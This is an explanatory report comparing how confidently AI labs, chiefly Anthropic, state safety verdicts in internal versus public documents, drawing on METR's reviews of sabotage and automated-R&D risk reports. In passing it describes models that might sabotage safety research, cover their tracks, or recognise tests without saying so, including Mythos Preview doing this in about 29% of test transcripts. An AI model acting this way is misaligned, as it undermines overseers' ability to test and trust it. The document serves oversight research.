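# How AI labs' stated confidence about safety changes between internal and public documents

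## What is being compared, and how is confidence measured in a text?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, discuss the safety of those models in many settings. Engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind argue about it in chat, and safety teams write long assessments that a few outsiders may see. The companies also publish test results, file documents with regulators, and send executives to talk to legislators and the press. The same claim can appear in several of these places, often in different words. Different wording can change the claim's confidence, meaning how likely the text makes the claim sound.

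In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which an outside evaluator read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Someone who thinks the speed-up is probably a bit under two, but might well be over, could consistently make both statements. But a person who reads only the public sentence will be more confident that the speed-up is below two than a person who reads the private one.

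Nothing guarantees that direction. A lab could also sound more worried in public than its staff do among themselves.

### The documents

Nine kinds of document matter, listed here in rough order of how many people read them. Practice varies from lab to lab.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reviews it first | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and memos | Any employee | Usually nobody | Colleagues |
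| Private reports | Safety teams | Managers and internal reviewers | Leadership, technical staff, sometimes an external evaluator |
| Research notes | One researcher or a small team | A few colleagues | Other researchers, inside the lab or on its technical blog |
| Papers | Research teams | The lab's own reviewers, sometimes academic referees | The research field |
| System cards | Many teams, shortly before a release | Safety, policy and legal staff | Customers, researchers, reporters |
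| Risk reports | Safety staff | Internal reviewers, sometimes an external evaluator | Policymakers, researchers, the public |
| Securities filings | Executives and lawyers | Auditors, banks, the regulator | Investors |
| Testimony | An executive or staff expert | Lawyers and policy staff | Legislators and the press |
| Executive statements | The executive | Press staff, or nobody | Everyone |

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report, published periodically, gives the lab's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or reviews its safety arguments. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, comes up most often.

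The public version of a report is often the private version with some passages removed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with redactions, alongside two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. Anthropic let METR and its own technical employees read the full text, and asked METR and the internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate.

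Labs can have ordinary reasons for cutting passages from the public version of a document. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A missing passage therefore proves nothing by itself, and the relevant comparison is whether the remaining sentences sound more confident than the full text did.

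### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim has four parts: what the lab claims, how strongly, for which models and uses, and on what evidence. The pilot report, for example, says that misaligned actions by AI models (harmful things the models do on their own, against their developers' intentions) might contribute to a later catastrophe. It rates the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The rating covers the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and it is based on what the authors knew, mostly up to August 20 of that year, about those models' capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

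Verdicts and the evidence for them should be compared separately, because comparing verdicts alone can miss a disagreement about the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but thought the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. METR based its own verdict partly on evidence that became available after the model's release, including results from its own tests.

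A claim's scope is also easy to lose. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a footnote limits the "very low risk" claim to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who repeated the claim in a talk about Anthropic's models in general would have extended it to a model it didn't cover.

Stated confidence can vary even within one argument. Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) for August calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" based on four supporting claims, none graded more strongly than "unlikely." That is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent, since several weak reasons can together support a strong conclusion. If they share an assumption that is wrong, the overall conclusion is too confident.

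### Five ways to sound surer without a false sentence

Suppose a team at an AI lab writes to its colleagues: "Our best guess is that AI makes our research about 1.9 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.9. This is for coding-heavy projects using the current model. Two of our five indicators point above 2." The team is estimating the AI research speed-up, which is how much faster a lab's models improve because AI helps with the research. Whoever turns this message into a public sentence can make it sound more confident in at least five ways.

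1. Drop a hedge, which is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. "Our best guess is that AI makes our research about 1.9 times as fast" becomes "AI makes our research about 1.9 times as fast."
2. Drop the range. The 1.9 stays and the 1.3 and 2.9 go.
3. Replace the estimate with "below the threshold." A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a lab's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for new measures. If the threshold is 2, then 1.9 is below it.
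4. Widen the scope. "Coding-heavy projects using the current model" becomes "our research." The broader sentence may be true as well, but the team never measured it.
5. Leave out the contrary evidence, in this case the two indicators above 2.

Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked trained annotators to rate about 1,500 scientific findings by how certain they sounded. Doubt about whether a claim was true made a finding sound much less certain, while doubt about a number or the size of an effect made only a small difference. If readers of safety documents respond similarly, removing a range will barely change how certain a sentence sounds, even though the range may be its most informative part.

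In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long blog commentary, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose, but made the praise conditional on presuming that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it." A reader of the public copy can't check that presumption, because the text doesn't show what was left out.

Shortening a text can make its claims sound more confident, even without bad intent. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the eight, the discussion section was the most cautious, and the abstract or the conclusion made the strongest claim. The study used one model and one publisher, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. These differences arose within single articles, as researchers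 described their own findings with no press office involved. The summary of a public report should therefore be compared with the summary of an internal one, not with its body.

### Calibration, with a worked example

Confident wording is fine when the confidence is warranted. The standard is calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches how often such claims turn out true. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of a hundred statements is well calibrated if about eighty prove true. A lab that writes "we cannot rule out" before every possible outcome is too cautious to be well calibrated if those outcomes almost never happen.

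Go back to the invented team and give its estimate a precise shape. Say the speed-up is log-normal, with a median of 1.9 and a log standard deviation of 0.25. Log-normal means that the logarithm of the speed-up follows the ordinary bell curve. That suits a multiplier, because it makes an error by a factor of 1.2 upwards exactly as likely as the same factor downwards. The middle 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% interval runs

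from 1.9 × e^(−1.645 × 0.25) ≈ 1.26 to 1.9 × e^(1.645 × 0.25) ≈ 2.87.

On the log scale, 2 is ln 2 − ln 1.9 ≈ 0.0513 above the median. With a standard deviation of 0.25, that is about 0.205 standard deviations. Roughly 42% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2 is roughly 42%.

The team thinks the speed-up is slightly more likely than not to be under 2. "Not yet a factor of 2" is true of its median, but readers can't infer from those words that the team sees a 42% chance of the speed-up exceeding 2. A second team with the same spread and a median of 1.5 could publish the identical sentence, though it would see only about a one in eight chance. That difference would presumably matter to a regulator deciding whether to act this month.

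The short version has some merit, because a threshold has to yield a yes or a no, and comparing the median with 2 is a defensible way to get one. But the lab should state that rule. Otherwise, most people will take the short version as a statement of fact, and if labs published a hundred such statements based on beliefs like the first team's, about 42 would be wrong.

Nobody will ever collect a hundred cases to check most safety verdicts against. Suppose a lab issues ten risk reports in a row that call the risk of catastrophe very low, and no catastrophe follows. The chance of that outcome was about 90% if the true risk was 1% per report, and still about 60% if it was 5%, so the record is weak evidence for telling the two apart, even though one risk is five times the other. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't generally make structured, standardised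 claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Comparing documents can therefore show that stated confidence differed between two texts, but will seldom show which was better calibrated.

### Reading confidence off the words

Counting hedges is the easiest way to measure confidence, but it works badly. In Pei and Jurgens's data, the number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with annotators' ratings of certainty. When they trained a simple statistical model only on the frequencies of hedge words, its predictions on new findings had essentially no correlation with the ratings (−0.02). One reason is that a sentence can express strong uncertainty without using any hedge on the standard list, as in their example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship."

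Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed people answers from a language model, worded with varying confidence, and asked for the lowest and highest probability that each wording conveyed. For English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide, and across the study some people gave ranges for the same phrase that didn't overlap. The difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may be smaller than the disagreement between two readers about what either phrase means. Some changes of wording don't change the meaning. For example, Anthropic's pilot report has "not completely negligible" where the blog post announcing it has "not fully negligible."

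Even a perfect measure of wording would not show how strong the writer's evidence is. A timid writer with excellent evidence can still fill a memo with "maybe."

### Matched pairs, and who gets to see them

The better method is to compare matched pairs, meaning two texts from one lab about the same claim, model and period, written for different readers. Each condition rules out an innocent explanation for a difference in confidence. For instance, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between one risk report and the next. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Both reports are public and the evidence had changed, so the new wording isn't evidence that Anthropic writes differently for different audiences.

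The best-known precedent is a study of an oil company, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017). Supran and Oreskes sorted 187 documents by how accessible they were and coded whether each one acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. One of them coded everything, and both independently coded a random 36 to check that they agreed. Of the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged it, but only 12% of the company's newspaper advertorials did. The documents aren't strictly matched pairs, since the internal ones run from 1977 to 1995 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, but the trend was the same when Supran and Oreskes compared only overlapping years. They also excused doubts that were reasonable when written, as anyone judging an old AI safety claim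 should.

ExxonMobil had accused its critics of cherry-picking and challenged people to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes responded by including everything relevant that the company had offered in its own defence. Cherry-picking is a worse problem with AI labs, because outsiders see internal documents only through evaluators, lawsuits, leaks and departing staff. Lawyers quote the passages that help their side, and departing employees may well remember best whatever made them leave. Leaks happen only when somebody wants to leak, as with a draft AI bill of Anthropic's in 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

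A hypothetical example shows how much selective disclosure can distort the picture. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 safety claims, each with an internal and a public version, and 50 of them sound much surer in public. If each of those 50 pairs has a 10% chance of coming out because it is embarrassing, and each of the others has a 0.5% chance, outsiders will see about five of each kind. They might conclude that half of the lab's claims shift, when the true figure is one in twenty. Outsiders can use the pairs that surface to prove that a shift happened and show how it worked, but not to estimate how common such shifts are.

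Evaluators filter the evidence differently, since they see material that nobody chose to embarrass the lab. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. But the lab usually has a say in what is published. According to the extract in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, when METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it wrote each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence to release.

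The amount that redaction keeps from the reader varies a lot, even with one lab and one evaluator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal text. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published sixteen days later, drew on much deeper access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them.

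## How does internal evidence become a published risk verdict?

Anthropic's risk reports offer the best view of this process because METR read much of the unpublished material behind them and published its own reviews. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' own harmful actions several times, always as "very low". Over the same months, the models became far more capable, and some of the tests behind the rating stopped being useful.

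### The pilot report

The pilot report of October 2025 was for practice. Anthropic's safety framework would require a full argument of this kind only for models above a certain threshold of AI research ability, and Anthropic (2025) had judged that Claude Opus 4 had not reached it. So no decision under the framework depended on the report's verdict.

The raw material was a mixture of capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and experience with earlier models. From it the authors drew three claims:

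- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The paper then examined nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or leaking its developer's secrets. For each one, it assessed how much reassurance came from the model's limits, its apparent goals and the company's safeguards. Based on these assessments, the paper rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible."

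Anthropic stated the claim about covering tracks without a hedge, but a few pages later it wrote that it was "not highly confident" in its elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training. It thought more effort might raise the scores noticeably. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and in this argument a less capable model is safer. In the summary, Anthropic expressed some of this doubt, saying it was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 couldn't carry out complex sabotage undetected. It based this claim mostly on the model's general unreliability and its similarity to earlier models, and less on the tests with weak elicitation, so the caveat weakens the claim less than it might seem to.

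The authors didn't assign a probability to "very low." They wrote that they didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on one, so a reader can't tell whether the phrase means one in a thousand or one in a million.

Anthropic gave the usual reasons for its redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It said it had weighed commercial sensitivity against the public benefit. METR read both versions and found the cuts small, reasonable and accurately marked in the text. The only cuts that mattered to METR's own assessment were details of how much Opus 4 and closely related models differed in capability. METR asked for a public summary of those details, and Anthropic added some information. If METR is right, the redactions did little to make this verdict sound more confident than it did in the full text.

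### Where the pilot's reviewers were less sure

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that examines the company's safety arguments, agreed with the report's stated level of risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. The report accepts most of those doubts.

METR also accepted the verdict, but with doubts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR argued that Anthropic had shown something about complex tasks and then relied on it for simple ones, so its conclusions about the model's inclination to misbehave and the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident." METR also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. These concerns "slightly reduced" METR's confidence in the overall verdict.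 The review describes the risk inconsistently, as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body.

The report was debated at length before it was published. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have addressed more than 11 of the earlier 23.

One correction changed more than wording. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so it matters whether training has pushed the model to leave certain things out. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.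 Nothing suggests that anyone was hiding the true answer. It seems that nobody had checked properly until METR asked for details. In this case, Anthropic made the overconfident statement privately.

### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026, Anthropic published a broader risk report with verdicts on four dangers. It rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." The verdict for novel weapons of those kinds was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty." The report rated the risk from automated research "very low," the only verdict without a qualifier. This is the risk that AI does research and development by itself and so speeds up dangerous technologies, including AI.

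Some of the weakest evidence was for Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to do all the research work of its staff. The natural way to show this is with tests that the model fails, but Anthropic was running out of them. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and saw steady progress, but had "low confidence" in that finding.

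So the verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles to get a more representative group than the heaviest users. It mainly asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act). Anthropic reported that nobody thought this more likely than not. The staff said the model couldn't manage vague week-long tasks by itself and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. They also estimated that it increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling).

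The result became tidier each time somebody retold it.

| Version | The result |
|---|---|
| First answers | Eleven chose "unlikely", three "likely", and two thought it already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | Fifteen put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered |
| Opus 4.6 system card | Five first answered otherwise, then had misread the threshold or grew more pessimistic |
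| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | "0 of 16 participants believed" it |
| February risk report | "None of the participants believed" it |

The system card disclosed the five, but only METR disclosed that one participant never answered the question. Its original review counted the omission as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic had told METR that the remaining participant "was clearly answering something different," which may well be true but does not make the response a "no."

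The risk report also made a smaller slip by leaving out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to scaffolding. Doubting that modest improvements would be enough is a weaker opinion than doubting that any improvements would be.

### What METR made of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains a longer list of objections, which vary in seriousness.

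The survey's framing may have influenced the answers. Staff saw the threshold at stake in the title and read in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input in ruling it in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. It classed both the framing and the selective follow-up as minor problems.

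METR also called the small sample a minor problem, but a sample that small can miss a minority view. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185). Five people in the actual sample initially reported this belief, but no longer did after Anthropic asked them again.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." People who put the chance at 45% or at 1% would both have chosen it, so a unanimous result could reflect an average estimate of 40% or 2%. A larger sample or a neutral title wouldn't have fixed this. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubted that the staff could make these judgements accurately, because it had seen in its own randomised trials with software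 developers how hard it is for people to estimate how AI affects their work.

Anthropic used the survey only as indirect evidence that catastrophe was very unlikely. It reasoned that a model that can't replace one junior researcher certainly can't replace a whole research staff. Even if the model had a 40% chance of being able to replace a junior researcher, its chance of being able to replace the whole staff could be tiny. But that depends largely on how much harder it is to replace the staff, and Anthropic supported this step mostly with its own belief that the gap was still wide.

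METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning that no survey could have filled. Anthropic treated full automation as the dangerous event, but progress might speed up enormously without it if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while humans only chose the direction. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

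### Why METR agreed anyway

METR still accepted the "very low" verdict, relying partly on its own later tests. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed without evidence from outside Anthropic's report. By the time it finished the review in late April, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, and nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which moved METR towards a lower estimate, but METR still needed the outside evidence to reach "very low."

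The lack of reports is decent evidence in this case, because the automation of a whole scientific field would be hard to miss. But that evidence takes months of public use to accumulate, so Anthropic couldn't cite it when it released Opus 4.6 and won't be able to cite it when it releases its next model. Anthropic's verdict was probably correct, but in METR's view the published argument didn't justify it. A company that keeps reaching correct verdicts this way will look well calibrated until it assesses a model for which the missing evidence would have contradicted the verdict.

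### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR had come across the same survey a few weeks earlier, while reviewing a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR reviewed that report twice, so readers can see how it changed after criticism. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews that month and recommended the one about the February version, because that was the version it first received.

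Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in both versions of its report, and METR agreed both times. METR's assessment of the supporting claims did change. In its first *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February version, METR only "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. This was partly because Anthropic had looked for the source of such goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could also produce them. In its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR no longer raised that objection and simply agreed. Altogether, the revision removed two significant and six minor issues.

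METR's main objections remained after Anthropic's revisions. It was still "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's tests. In both reviews, METR pointed to misbehaviour that those tests hadn't caught and to the lack of a thorough study of evaluation awareness. It also still thought that the report did little to show what the model couldn't do. The sentence about "0 of 16 participants" was still there in March, and METR again wrote that it "somewhat overstates the results." Anthropic's revisions strengthened the argument where better explanation was enough, but the claims that needed more evidence mostly kept their original wording and confidence.

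METR added that several weeks of public use without a major incident made it more sure of the verdict. This verdict therefore already relied partly on the evidence that would later be needed to uphold the verdict on automated research.

In one case the public text made the model look more dangerous than the private evidence did. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so, and called this concerning. Privately, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR then became slightly less worried about that ability, and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes. This response seems right, because an error that exaggerates a danger still shows that errors can go undetected.

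METR's own wording also changed between the two reviews. In February, METR thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from its predecessor for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance. In March, it said the differences were "plausibly" too big. But METR had also called some of its own measurements "very uncertain" in February, and the March review dropped those words, so it is hard to say which version is more confident overall.

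### Mythos Preview: "very low, but higher"

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up from Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been from their predecessors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." In the system card, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model so far and the one that likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk."

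A model can be better behaved than an older one and still pose more risk. To cause harm by itself, a model has to attempt something harmful and succeed, and Anthropic assessed the two separately. In an invented example, an older model makes a serious attempt with probability 2 in 10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, for a total risk of 1 in 100,000. A newer model makes an attempt with probability 1 in 10,000, but it is more capable and succeeds 20% of the time, for a total risk of 2 in 100,000. The newer model is twice as risky, but most people would call both risks very low. They might well say the same if the risk had gone up tenfold, so the phrase "very low, but higher" doesn't tell readers how much the risk rose.

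In the body of the report, Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" that the model wouldn't attempt any of the six kinds of harm it considered, and less confidence than for earlier models. It admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In its summary of the six, it graded no reason for reassurance above "moderate." One of those reasons, that the model probably isn't inclined to try, appears under all six and rests largely on behavioural tests, so the six arguments aren't independent. METR had made a similar complaint about three of the eight pathways in the Opus 4.6 report.

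Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic argued that this awareness didn't significantly undermine its conclusion, since it had also drawn on a lot of real use inside the company. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was more cautious about its own tests. The model hadn't spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in them, but the institute wrote that it couldn't rule out different behaviour outside a test. The institute had less evidence than Anthropic, so some difference in confidence is reasonable.

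Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." In Anthropic's report, those words follow "we therefore determine with moderate confidence that." Redwood's summary of the conclusion omits this qualifier, which makes Anthropic sound more certain than it was.

The timing also drew a complaint. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, apparently the same day it published the risk report that presented Opus 4.6 as its most capable model. Its safety framework requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that outside partners had access well before the discussion appeared on 7 April. If the post is right,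 the newest public verdict was for a while about a weaker model than the one already in use.

### The argument over an "achievable path"

The sharpest dispute was about a single sentence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The 7 April version said that the company would need to speed up its work on reducing risk to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so."

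A critic objected in public that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an achievable path to keeping risk low if AI advanced as fast as the company expected. The critic defined an achievable path as one with more than a 10% chance of working, and low risk as a total existential risk from Anthropic's activities that a reasonable evaluator, judging in advance, would put below 2%. The critic thought Anthropic would probably not cause an existential catastrophe, but that is compatible with a risk well above 2%.

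Anthropic replied that it had meant only the particular failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and it changed the report on 10 April. The new version says that "for at least" those failures there is "an achievable path to significant improvement." This narrows the scope and also sets a more modest goal, because risk can improve significantly and still not be low. Anthropic's changelog says the edit clarifies which risks the passage was about, but doesn't mention the change of goal. Most people would have read the original sentence as being about keeping risk low in general. It may just have been badly worded, as Anthropic said, but outsiders can't check what Anthropic believed when it wrote the sentence.

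The critic also claimed that Anthropic's employees, especially those who wrote the report, often don't believe in such a path if the company builds much more powerful AI within five years. This is one outsider's account of other people's private views, so it is limited evidence, but it has some public support. An Anthropic employee, writing about the company's new safety framework, had doubted that either the new version or the old one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. That doesn't flatly contradict the sentence of 7 April, since governments could still do what a voluntary policy can't, but it sounds much less hopeful.

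## How did the private and public versions of one risk report differ?

METR could compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, whereas nobody outside the company could check the "achievable path" sentence against a private version. METR read the private text along with a lot of other unpublished data, and in November it published a review of the section on automated research. Both versions of the report describe the same models at the same date, so they are the closest matched pair on record.

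Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July. One of its main questions was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, because a doubling is the threshold for automated AI research in the company's safety framework.

### A little under two

In the public version, Anthropic answered "not yet by a factor of 2," while in the private version it said a speed-up of more than a factor of 2 was plausible. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low.

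An estimate just below 2 is more worrying than the public sentence suggests, but Anthropic also privately suspected that the estimate was too high. Quoting only the line about exceeding 2 makes the company sound more alarmed in private than it was.

Anthropic also expressed some doubt in public, writing that it had not yet met the threshold but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. Its clearest tests had stopped showing gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Readers knew that Anthropic had become less sure, but they couldn't tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" how close the estimate was to 2.

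Brinsa writes that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The arithmetic supports METR's position. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. When METR later made its own estimate from benchmark scores, the 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 were similarly uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which lowers that chance somewhat.

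### A threshold that July's models may have crossed

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast models are improving, while the risk verdict covers the models that existed in July. A doubled pace mainly raises concern about later models, which will arrive sooner than people had planned for.

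*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition of the threshold from the July version of Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when the increase is plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" describes only the speed-up so far, so it doesn't rule out that Anthropic met the threshold by expecting a doubling. By early November, Anthropic had written in its prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

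Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report. She went further than her colleagues' verdict on July, concluding from their later findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She may well be right, but those findings don't quite establish it. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the framework uses the fastest sustained rate. METR also limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, while the framework refers to overall progress.

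Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since its February report, along with the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold changed from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said its models may significantly help such people but don't meet the new threshold. A reader who misses the rewording will think the matching February and August verdicts came from the same test.

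### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of a much larger investigation. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

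Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described this range as a confidence interval, which makes a loose judgement sound like a statistical result.

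Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends heavily on the method.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
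| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR got most of the spread in the next row by changing its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's two explanations for the 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

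Unreleased models substantially affected the result. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely. He also recalls that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. In August the company had told the public it was at most 2. A true figure of 1.97 would fit both statements, though they leave quite different impressions.

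METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

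Staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra uses a simple model to show why the poll result doesn't contradict a company-wide figure of 2.

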